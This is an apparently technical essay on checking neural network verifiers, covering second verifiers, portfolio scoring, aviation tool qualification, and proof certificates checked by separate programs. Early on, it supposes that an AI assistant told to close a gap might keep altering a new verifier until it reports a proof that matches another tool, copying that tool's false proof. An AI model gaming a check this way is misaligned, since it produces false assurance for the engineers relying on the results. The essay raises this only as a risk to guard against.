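Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing a program several times. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made this much cheaper and that people have begun to experiment with writing many versions of a program from one specification. In verification, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8.

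The new tool's value as a check depends on how its developers tested it, which the competition entry doesn't describe. Verdicts from earlier competitions are online, and developers could easily compare their own results against them. Using those verdicts to look for missed counterexamples is safe, because anyone can replay a counterexample. But if α,β-CROWN has reported a proof and the new tool returns "unknown", a developer, or an AI assistant instructed to close the gap, may keep changing the new tool until it also reports a proof. If the old verdict was false, "unknown" was the right result, and the changes have copied α,β-CROWN's error into the new tool.

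There is no evidence that this happened with Vibecheck. It found a few violations that α,β-CROWN missed, so it doesn't just reproduce the other tool's answers. But a clean penalty record can't rule out copied false proofs, because the competition would credit both tools for them.

The language model could be another shared influence. α,β-CROWN and auto_LiRPA are public, and a model trained on public code may have learned their conventions, including any wrong ones. One easy test would be to run Vibecheck on the average-pooling networks with hidden counterexamples from the original SoundnessBench. False proofs there would suggest that the new code inherited the assumption about the stride. Correct verdicts would be mildly reassuring, though the developers may have known about that bug.

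### Comparing bounds instead of verdicts

Bright, written in JAX, and Luna, written in C++, reimplement the kind of bound propagation that α,β-CROWN uses. Sharing a method makes them weaker as independent checks but better for finding coding errors. Once the user sets the slopes, CROWN's bound has a single value, so two correct programs must agree on it except for rounding.

For the small network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], the program with the missing intercept gives an upper bound of 0 instead of 1. Both it and a correct program rule out y > 1.5, so checking this property reveals the bug only if we compare their bounds as well as their verdicts.

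With a different method, the comparison is less exact but still possible. A standard zonotope calculation encloses the two units as follows, where e₁ and e₂ can each be anything from −1 to 1:

ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₁

ReLU(−x) = −0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₂

Adding them gives 0.5 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂, so y lies in [0, 1]. These bounds match CROWN's, but in larger networks two sound methods will usually give different bounds. When they differ, the user can check only that the two ranges overlap, since both must contain the network's true outputs. The faulty program's upper bound of 0 would pass that check, because the zonotope's lower bound is 0.

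α,β-CROWN's developers could use both kinds of comparison. A reimplementation would test every hidden unit's bounds on every type of layer, including networks that neither tool can verify completely. Another method is still necessary in case the mistake lies in something that the implementations have in common.

### Why portfolios pull the other way

Research on combining verifiers usually aims to solve more problems rather than to check the verifiers' verdicts against each other. A portfolio runs several tools and accepts the first verdict. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of problems the portfolio would not solve without it. Another measure, the Shapley value, averages a tool's contribution over every order in which the tools could join the portfolio.

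For example, if tool A solves problems 1, 2 and 3 and tool B solves problems 3 and 4, the portfolio solves all four. The marginal contributions are 2 and 1. The Shapley values are 2.5 and 1.5, because each tool gets half the credit for problem 3. Problem 3 is also the only one on which either tool can confirm the other's verdict.

Tools that complement each other well therefore provide few second opinions. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN both performed well on fully connected networks, but each solved many problems that the other did not. A portfolio containing both would solve more problems than either tool alone, but many of its answers would come from only one of them and could not be checked against the other.

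A portfolio can also make false proofs more common. With the error rates from the illustration, accepting a proof from either tool could lead to about 20 false proofs per 10,000 cases, while requiring both tools to prove the result would reduce that to one. A paper that uses a portfolio should list which tool proved each result, so that a later bug report about one tool doesn't cast doubt on every result.

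Nobody seems to have counted how often papers confirm their results with a second verifier. Kaulen's certified accuracies, at least, came from α,β-CROWN alone.

### What aviation asks of a tool

Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers must qualify a tool before relying on it to replace, reduce or automate a required activity if nobody verifies its output. The companion standard DO-330 describes how.

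A neural network verifier cannot put a fault into the aircraft's software, but it can fail to detect one. For the most critical software, the requirements for the verifier become stricter if engineers also use its result to justify skipping another check, such as a set of tests. The applicant must then provide evidence about the verifier's requirements and development, as well as show that it works as intended in its normal setting.

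Qualifying α,β-CROWN would be hard because qualification applies to a particular version and use, and the program depends on auto_LiRPA, PyTorch and sometimes Gurobi, all of which change. None of the 13 competition entries from 2026 mentions qualification. A second verifier might help by checking the first one's output, but an applicant would have to convince the authority that the two don't share the part that could fail.

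In 2023, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a report on using formal methods to gain assurance about learned components. The competition has a Collins benchmark for predictive maintenance, with networks that estimate how much longer a part will last. Eleven of the 13 tools in 2026 list it among their benchmarks, so an applicant should have several verifiers to choose from for networks of this size.

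### Cross-checking one result

ACAS Xu property 6, which requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away, is a convenient example because the network is small. Suppose α,β-CROWN has returned "unsat" and an engineer wants to confirm it with nnenum, using GLPK instead of Gurobi. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Give both tools the same original network and specification files, and record a checksum of each. The engineer should not use the network that MathWorks rescales for its example, since a mistake in the rescaling would affect both verdicts.
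2. Ask a colleague to write the specification again from the plain-language requirement. Run the network on many random inputs, some outside the region, and check that both specifications agree about which ones are violations. Without this step, both tools could prove the wrong property perfectly.
3. Run α,β-CROWN in 64-bit mode, and use double precision in the second tool if it has the option. Record the versions, settings and solvers.
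4. Run both tools again with a slightly stricter threshold, to leave room for rounding in the deployed network.
5. Replay any counterexample in ONNX Runtime and in the software that will run the network, without tolerance on the inputs.

The engineer should decide how to handle disagreements before running anything, because it's tempting to explain away an inconvenient result afterwards.

| Second tool's answer | What to do with the first tool's proof |
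|---|---|
| unsat | Report that two tools proved the property, and list the parts they share |
| sat, and the replay confirms the violation | Withdraw the proof and recheck other results from the same version |
| sat, but the output falls just short of a violation | Treat the property as unsettled and examine the rounding errors |
| sat, but the counterexample is invalid | Repair or replace the second tool and run the check again |
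| unknown | Report that one tool proved the property |

One valid counterexample outweighs any number of reported proofs, as in the competition. Swedish railway engineers were similarly cautious when they controlled signals with two separately written programs. Knight and Leveson write that the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

### When no second tool can finish

A second verifier often cannot confirm the results that most need checking. On Kaulen's certified-training benchmark, Vibecheck could not confirm at least five of α,β-CROWN's proofs. Unconfirmed proofs tend to need more splitting or tighter bounds than the others, which gives a bug or rounding error more chances to affect the result. An error rate measured only on the easy proofs would therefore be too low for the rest.

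For a network with few inputs, the engineer can make the problem easier for the second tool by first dividing the input region into smaller boxes. The drone-stability networks in lsnc_relu have six inputs, so cutting each input's range into four gives 4^6 = 4,096 boxes. If the second tool proves the property on every box, the property holds on the whole region, and the engineer can easily check that the boxes leave no gaps. PyRAT and NNV proved nothing on this benchmark in 2026 but may do better on smaller boxes, and either would be a more independent check than Vibecheck.

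Splitting the box doesn't work for photographs, because even cutting each of 3,072 ranges in half would create 2^3072 boxes. The engineer can instead ask the second tool about a smaller ε, for example one brightness step instead of two. A proof for the smaller ε would be evidence against a serious mistake in reading the network, but it wouldn't cover the outer part of the original box, where a violation is more likely.

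Comparing the bounds on individual layers is more informative for such networks, if the second program supports every layer. Bright could do this for a convolutional classifier with ReLUs but not for a vision transformer. The comparison also doesn't check the search, so it would miss an error where α,β-CROWN lost part of the region while splitting.

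## Proofs that a separate program can check

A second verifier has to solve the problem from scratch, but checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. If the first verifier recorded how it reached "unsat" in a proof certificate, a small separate program could check the certificate, and users would have to trust that program instead of the verifier. Solvers for logical formulas have long produced such certificates. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added them to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* and knew of no earlier neural network verifier that had them.

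### A certificate worked by hand

Isac and colleagues explain their method with a network that has two inputs and two hidden ReLUs. The first ReLU receives x₁ − x₂. The second receives −2 times the first one's output, and outputs y, the network's output. The input x₁ ranges from 2 to 3 and x₂ from −1 to 1, and the property is violated if y is between 0.25 and 0.5.

The verifier splits on whether each unit is active, which leaves three cases. The network is linear in each, so the verifier only has to show that a list of linear inequalities has no solution. If both units are active, any violation would have to satisfy these three:

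- x₁ − 2 ≥ 0, because x₁ is at least 2.
- 1 − x₂ ≥ 0, because x₂ is at most 1.
- −2x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 0, because an active unit's input can't be negative.

Adding the first two constraints to half of the third cancels both variables and leaves −1 ≥ 0. No input can make that true, so this case contains no violation. The certificate for the case is the three multipliers: 1, 1 and ½.

| Case | Inequalities and their multipliers | Sum |
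|---|---|---|
| First unit inactive | x₁ − 2 ≥ 0 (×1), 1 − x₂ ≥ 0 (×1), x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0 (×1) | −1 ≥ 0 |
| First active, second inactive | y − 0.25 ≥ 0 with y = 0 (×4) | −1 ≥ 0 |
| Both active | x₁ − 2 ≥ 0 (×1), 1 − x₂ ≥ 0 (×1), −2x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 0 (×½) | −1 ≥ 0 |

Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a case is empty. For any finite list of linear inequalities, either some values satisfy them all, or non-negative multipliers combine them into 0 ≥ 1. Both can't happen, because values that satisfied every inequality would also satisfy any such combination, and 0 ≥ 1 is false.

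A verifier can therefore find the multipliers by any method, even an unreliable one, because the checker rejects any that don't produce the contradiction. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that with d variables, d + 1 non-zero multipliers are always enough. If the splits fix every unit in a CIFAR-10 classifier, the only variables left are the 3,072 inputs, so each case needs at most 3,073 non-zero multipliers.

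The cases form a tree, with a split at each internal node and a set of multipliers at each leaf. The checker confirms that the tree starts from the right network and specification, that every split includes both states of the unit, and that every leaf's sum is a contradiction. Checking the splits catches a type of bug that SoundnessBench could hardly detect. If a verifier loses one case in a million, its tree is missing a branch, and the checker rejects the tree whether or not the property is true.

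### What certificates cost in Marabou

Isac and colleagues tested Marabou on 180 ACAS Xu problems, and it reported 113 of them as unsat. The proof trees for those 113 had over 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per property. The checker rejected 77 leaves, spread over 16 properties. Isac and colleagues gave those 77 to cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver that uses more reliable arithmetic, and it proved each one empty in under 20 seconds. Marabou's unsat verdicts were therefore right, although some of its certificates contained errors.

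Producing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than the original verification. To get these results, Isac and colleagues switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, so a user who needs certificates may also have to accept a slower verifier. Two years later, *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still listed only some of the tool's features as compatible with proof production.

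Producing proofs adds little overhead, partly because Marabou doesn't keep a separate proof of every fact it derives. One run can tighten the limits on its variables thousands of times. For each variable, Marabou stores one list of multipliers that derives the current lower limit from the original constraints and another that does the same for the upper limit, and it updates these lists as the limits change. Some deductions about ReLUs can't be made by adding inequalities. For example, if a unit's output is at most 5, so is its input. Marabou records these deductions as lemmas, and the checker accepts a lemma only if a rule on its fixed list justifies it.

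Certificates can still become very large, since the number of leaves can double with each split. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a way to remove learned facts that the final proof doesn't use. Its best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the running time.

Another approach is to prove the property for a smaller, simplified network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher et al., 2025) combines this proof with a second one showing that the simplification is sound, so that the result carries over to the original network. A smaller network has fewer units to split on, which could make the tree much smaller. The method is still a work in progress, and its usefulness will depend on the size of the soundness proof.

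### Checking the checker

Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou and far simpler than the search, but it is written in C++, computes in floating point, and has not been proved correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that developers should prove the checker correct rather than the verifier, because verifiers are too complex and too heavily optimised for anyone to do this.

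Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, wrote such a checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Their proof that the checker is correct includes a proof of Farkas' lemma. The extra assurance makes checking slower. An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), let users save time by choosing faster data structures that nobody had proved correct, or by accepting parts of a certificate without checking them.

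Developers can also use a proof format that existing checkers support. *PICID* (2025) translates Marabou's proofs into Alethe, a format from the logic-solving community. Marabou now tests each set of multipliers before recording it. If the test fails, Marabou marks that case for a more numerically stable solver, which may repair the proof or show that the verdict was wrong.

### Split trees from α,β-CROWN

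α,β-CROWN can already produce a simpler kind of certificate. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, modified α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to write out their split trees. For each leaf, the file lists which units are active and which are inactive, but gives no multipliers.

Without multipliers, the checker has to prove each leaf again. It builds its own description of the network, adds the states listed for the leaf and uses Gurobi to check whether any violation remains. The checker has about 800 lines of code, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT have about 20,000 each. Because it doesn't use the verifier's bounds, a false proof caused by a bug in auto_LiRPA should fail the check.

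The test set had 400 true properties of 16 image classifiers with up to 1.7 million parameters. With 1,000 seconds for both proving and checking, NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 363 properties, while Marabou and its own checker completed 70. Much of that gap may be due to Marabou's slower search. On 54 properties that Marabou had proved, the longest check took 38 seconds with the new checker and 785 seconds with Marabou's. Across two settings of each of the other two verifiers, the new checker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs.

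The next table shows proof sizes for each tool's better setting. A unit is undecided if it could still be either active or inactive when the checker reaches a leaf.

| Verifier | Leaves per proof, mean | Leaves, median | Undecided units, mean | Undecided units, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 230 | 180 | 414 | 179 |
| NeuralSAT | 95 | 36 | 601 | 545 |

The undecided units make these leaves much harder to check than Marabou's. Gurobi may have to search through combinations of the units' states, so checking one leaf can in principle be as hard as solving a whole verification problem. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* gives this difficulty as the reason the checker could not finish some proofs.

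The checker also relies on Gurobi being correct, and Gurobi computes in floating point. α,β-CROWN uses the same solver on some problems, so an error in Gurobi could produce a false proof and then lead the checker to accept it. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers to guard against this.

Neither these experiments nor those by Isac and colleagues found a false verdict. That is mildly reassuring about the verifiers, but it means the checkers haven't been tested on the errors they are meant to catch. A useful test would be to run the 2024 version of α,β-CROWN on SoundnessBench's average-pooling networks and see whether a checker rejects its false proofs.

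### Turning a CROWN bound into multipliers

The bounds themselves can supply a certificate that needs no solver. In the earlier example y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x from −1 to 1, CROWN encloses each unit's output under a straight line. Call the two outputs h₁ and h₂, and let a violation be y ≥ 1.5. The two lines and the violation condition give three quantities that can't be negative:

(0.5x + 0.5 − h₁) + (−0.5x + 0.5 − h₂) + (h₁ + h₂ − 1.5) = −0.5.

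This is the contradiction that Farkas' lemma guarantees, and doubling every multiplier turns it into 0 ≥ 1. This contradiction covers the whole region without a split. In general, the weights that CROWN computes backward through the network are the multipliers, and β supplies the multipliers for the split conditions.

The checker would have to compute the lines itself from each unit's lower and upper limits. It would then reject the false proof, from the program with the missing intercept, that y never reaches 0.5. That proof needs the lines 0.5x and −0.5x, but the correct lines give a sum of +0.5, which is not a contradiction. A checker that reads the stride of an average-pooling layer correctly would also reject proofs that depend on the wrong windows.

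Rounding in the verifier needn't invalidate the certificate. Suppose slightly wrong multipliers leave 0.0000001x where the terms in x should cancel. On this region the leftover is at most 0.0000001, so the sum is still below −0.49. The checker can treat each floating-point multiplier as an exact fraction and do the remaining arithmetic without rounding. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time this check takes grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. The check may fail if the property holds by less than the rounding error, which is a useful warning.

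### Why graphics processors make this hard

α,β-CROWN is fast because it computes bounds in bulk and keeps very little. Li and colleagues report that it can process tens of thousands of parts of a region at once on a graphics processor. A certificate would have to preserve the numbers behind every part that the verifier discards.

The limits on hidden units take the most space, because every line depends on them and each limit needs its own proof. In a network with 10,000 unstable units, each unit has two limits, and each limit may use a different slope for up to 10,000 other units. A rough upper estimate is therefore 200 million slopes, or 800 megabytes in single precision, before the first split. The final bound requires up to 10,000 more slopes per leaf, so a million leaves would need another 40 gigabytes. Sharing slopes between limits or keeping the same limits after a split would save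 a lot of space but loosen the bounds.

A certificate can be shorter if the checker does more of the computation. In the extreme case, the certificate is just a list of splits. But a checker that repeats the bound propagation in exact fractions loses the speed of the graphics processor, which is built for fixed-length numbers. The fractions also tend to get longer as they pass through the layers.

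α,β-CROWN's other methods would need certificates too. It sends some smaller networks to Gurobi and adds extra constraints, called cutting planes, to tighten other problems. For a sine or a Tanh, the checker would also need a proof that the straight lines enclose the curve, which Farkas' lemma doesn't provide.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) takes a step towards such certificates. Huan Zhang and Xiangru Zhong, who lead the α,β-CROWN team, are among its co-authors. TorchLean is written in Lean, a programming language with a small core that checks mathematical proofs. Its certificates contain the slopes, the limits and linear bounds for the units, and optionally the states that the splits have fixed. The checker repeats each step and accepts the certificate only if the results agree.

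On 30 robustness problems for handwritten digits, TorchLean's own version of CROWN proved six properties, with or without tuned slopes. α-CROWN on a graphics processor proved 13, but George and colleagues don't count its results as checked until Lean has replayed them. Even the six proofs from TorchLean's version use ordinary floating-point operations, whose behavior Lean's core can't verify. TorchLean doesn't yet include the branch-and-bound search.

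TorchLean also includes a bit-by-bit model of single-precision arithmetic that can be used in Lean proofs, but one stage of training a controller took about 1,212 seconds with this model, compared with about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch.

### A certifier with proved code

A verifier doesn't need to produce a certificate for each verdict if developers can prove its code correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents such a proof for a certifier based on Lipschitz constants. The certifier is written in Dafny, a language whose compiler checks that a program meets its specification. The specification requires that whenever the program reports an output as certified, no input within the chosen distance gets a different label.

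This was practical because the method is simple. The program computes its Lipschitz constants by multiplying limits on how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, then checks whether the predicted label's lead over every other label is large enough. Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. α,β-CROWN is large and changes every year, so proving it correct would be a huge task.

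AI may reduce the effort needed to write such proofs. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the machine-checked mathematics behind the rounding-aware certifier, then audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements. The proof assistant checks the steps in between, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

Tobler and colleagues also found serious faults in an earlier certifier of the same kind, whose developers had not proved its code correct:

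- It could compute far too small a Lipschitz constant for networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which barely changes what the network does. The certifier then reported that an ordinary digit classifier was both correct and robust on 98.42% of test images at a distance of 1.58. They found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images.
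- It certified any output in which all the scores were equal, at any distance. An attacker who knew the weights could search for such inputs.
- For networks with very tiny weights, rounding could reduce the Lipschitz constant to zero.

Its method for estimating how much a layer stretches distances was also unsafe in principle, because it approaches the true value from below. Stopping early gives an estimate that is too small. The Dafny program uses a method that approaches the true value from above, so stopping early only weakens the guarantee.

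The proof assumes a network of fully connected layers with ReLUs and no constant terms. It also assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, which is why Murray could refute some of the certifier's results with altered weights. The certifier computes in exact fractions, which makes it slow on large networks. Murray's later version computes the same limits in double precision, tracks the rounding error and runs orders of magnitude faster, but its code has not been proved correct.

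### Witnesses in software verification

SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, already asks tools for evidence, called a witness, whether they report that a program has a bug or that it is correct. A witness for a bug describes a path to the error, and a witness for correctness contains invariants, which are facts that hold every time the program reaches a given point. For a loop that starts a counter at 0 and adds 2 each time, "the counter is even" is an invariant. A separate program, called a validator, then uses the invariants to try to repeat the proof.

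Duong and colleagues' split trees similarly make the second proof easier but don't replace it. SV-COMP's validators are often complete verifiers, so a confirmed witness is closer to two tools agreeing than to a check by a tiny trusted program. Marabou's multipliers provide stronger evidence, since the checker only has to add up inequalities and inspect the tree.

VNN-COMP's organisers have named proofs of unsat verdicts as a long-term goal. If the competition required them, an "unsat" without a proof would not count, even on benchmarks where no competitor can find a violation. Such a rule would have helped with ACT's 200 vision-transformer verdicts from 2026, but it would have been difficult to apply. Duong and colleagues' checker could not have checked those verdicts, because it supports only ReLU networks with fully connected and convolutional layers.

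Requiring proofs for every benchmark now would push the competition back towards simple networks. A better start would be a bonus for checked proofs on the benchmarks that existing formats support. Checking proofs would also increase the cost of renting computers, which Ladner and colleagues already describe as high.

### What a checked proof still assumes

No checker can verify that the specification expresses what the engineer wanted, and the network file can differ from the network in use. George and colleagues note that some export tools record only the operations that run on one example, so they can miss behaviour that depends on the input. A mistake in how an image is padded at its edges can result in a valid certificate for a slightly different network. In Isac and colleagues' version of Marabou, the proof began only after the tool had simplified the problem, so the checker could miss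 a mistake in the simplification unless it compared the start of the proof with the original files.

The systems differ in the arithmetic they use and in the code that users still have to trust.

| System | Arithmetic in the check | Code that users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou with its built-in checker | Floating point | The checker |
| Marabou with the Imandra checker | Exact | Imandra |
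| α,β-CROWN with Duong and colleagues' checker | Floating point | The checker and Gurobi |
| TorchLean on the 30 digit problems | Floating point | Lean, its floating-point code and a file converter |
| Tobler and colleagues' certifier | Exact | Dafny and its compiler |

A checker that uses exact arithmetic can accept a proof that doesn't cover the deployed network, because the deployed network rounds. A Farkas certificate for one of Murray's altered networks could pass every check, since the large constants cancel exactly in the inequalities. To cover the deployed network, the inequalities would have to let each unit's value differ from the exact one by up to a proven rounding margin. TorchLean contains theorems that could supply such margins, but its checks on the 30 digit problems don't use them.
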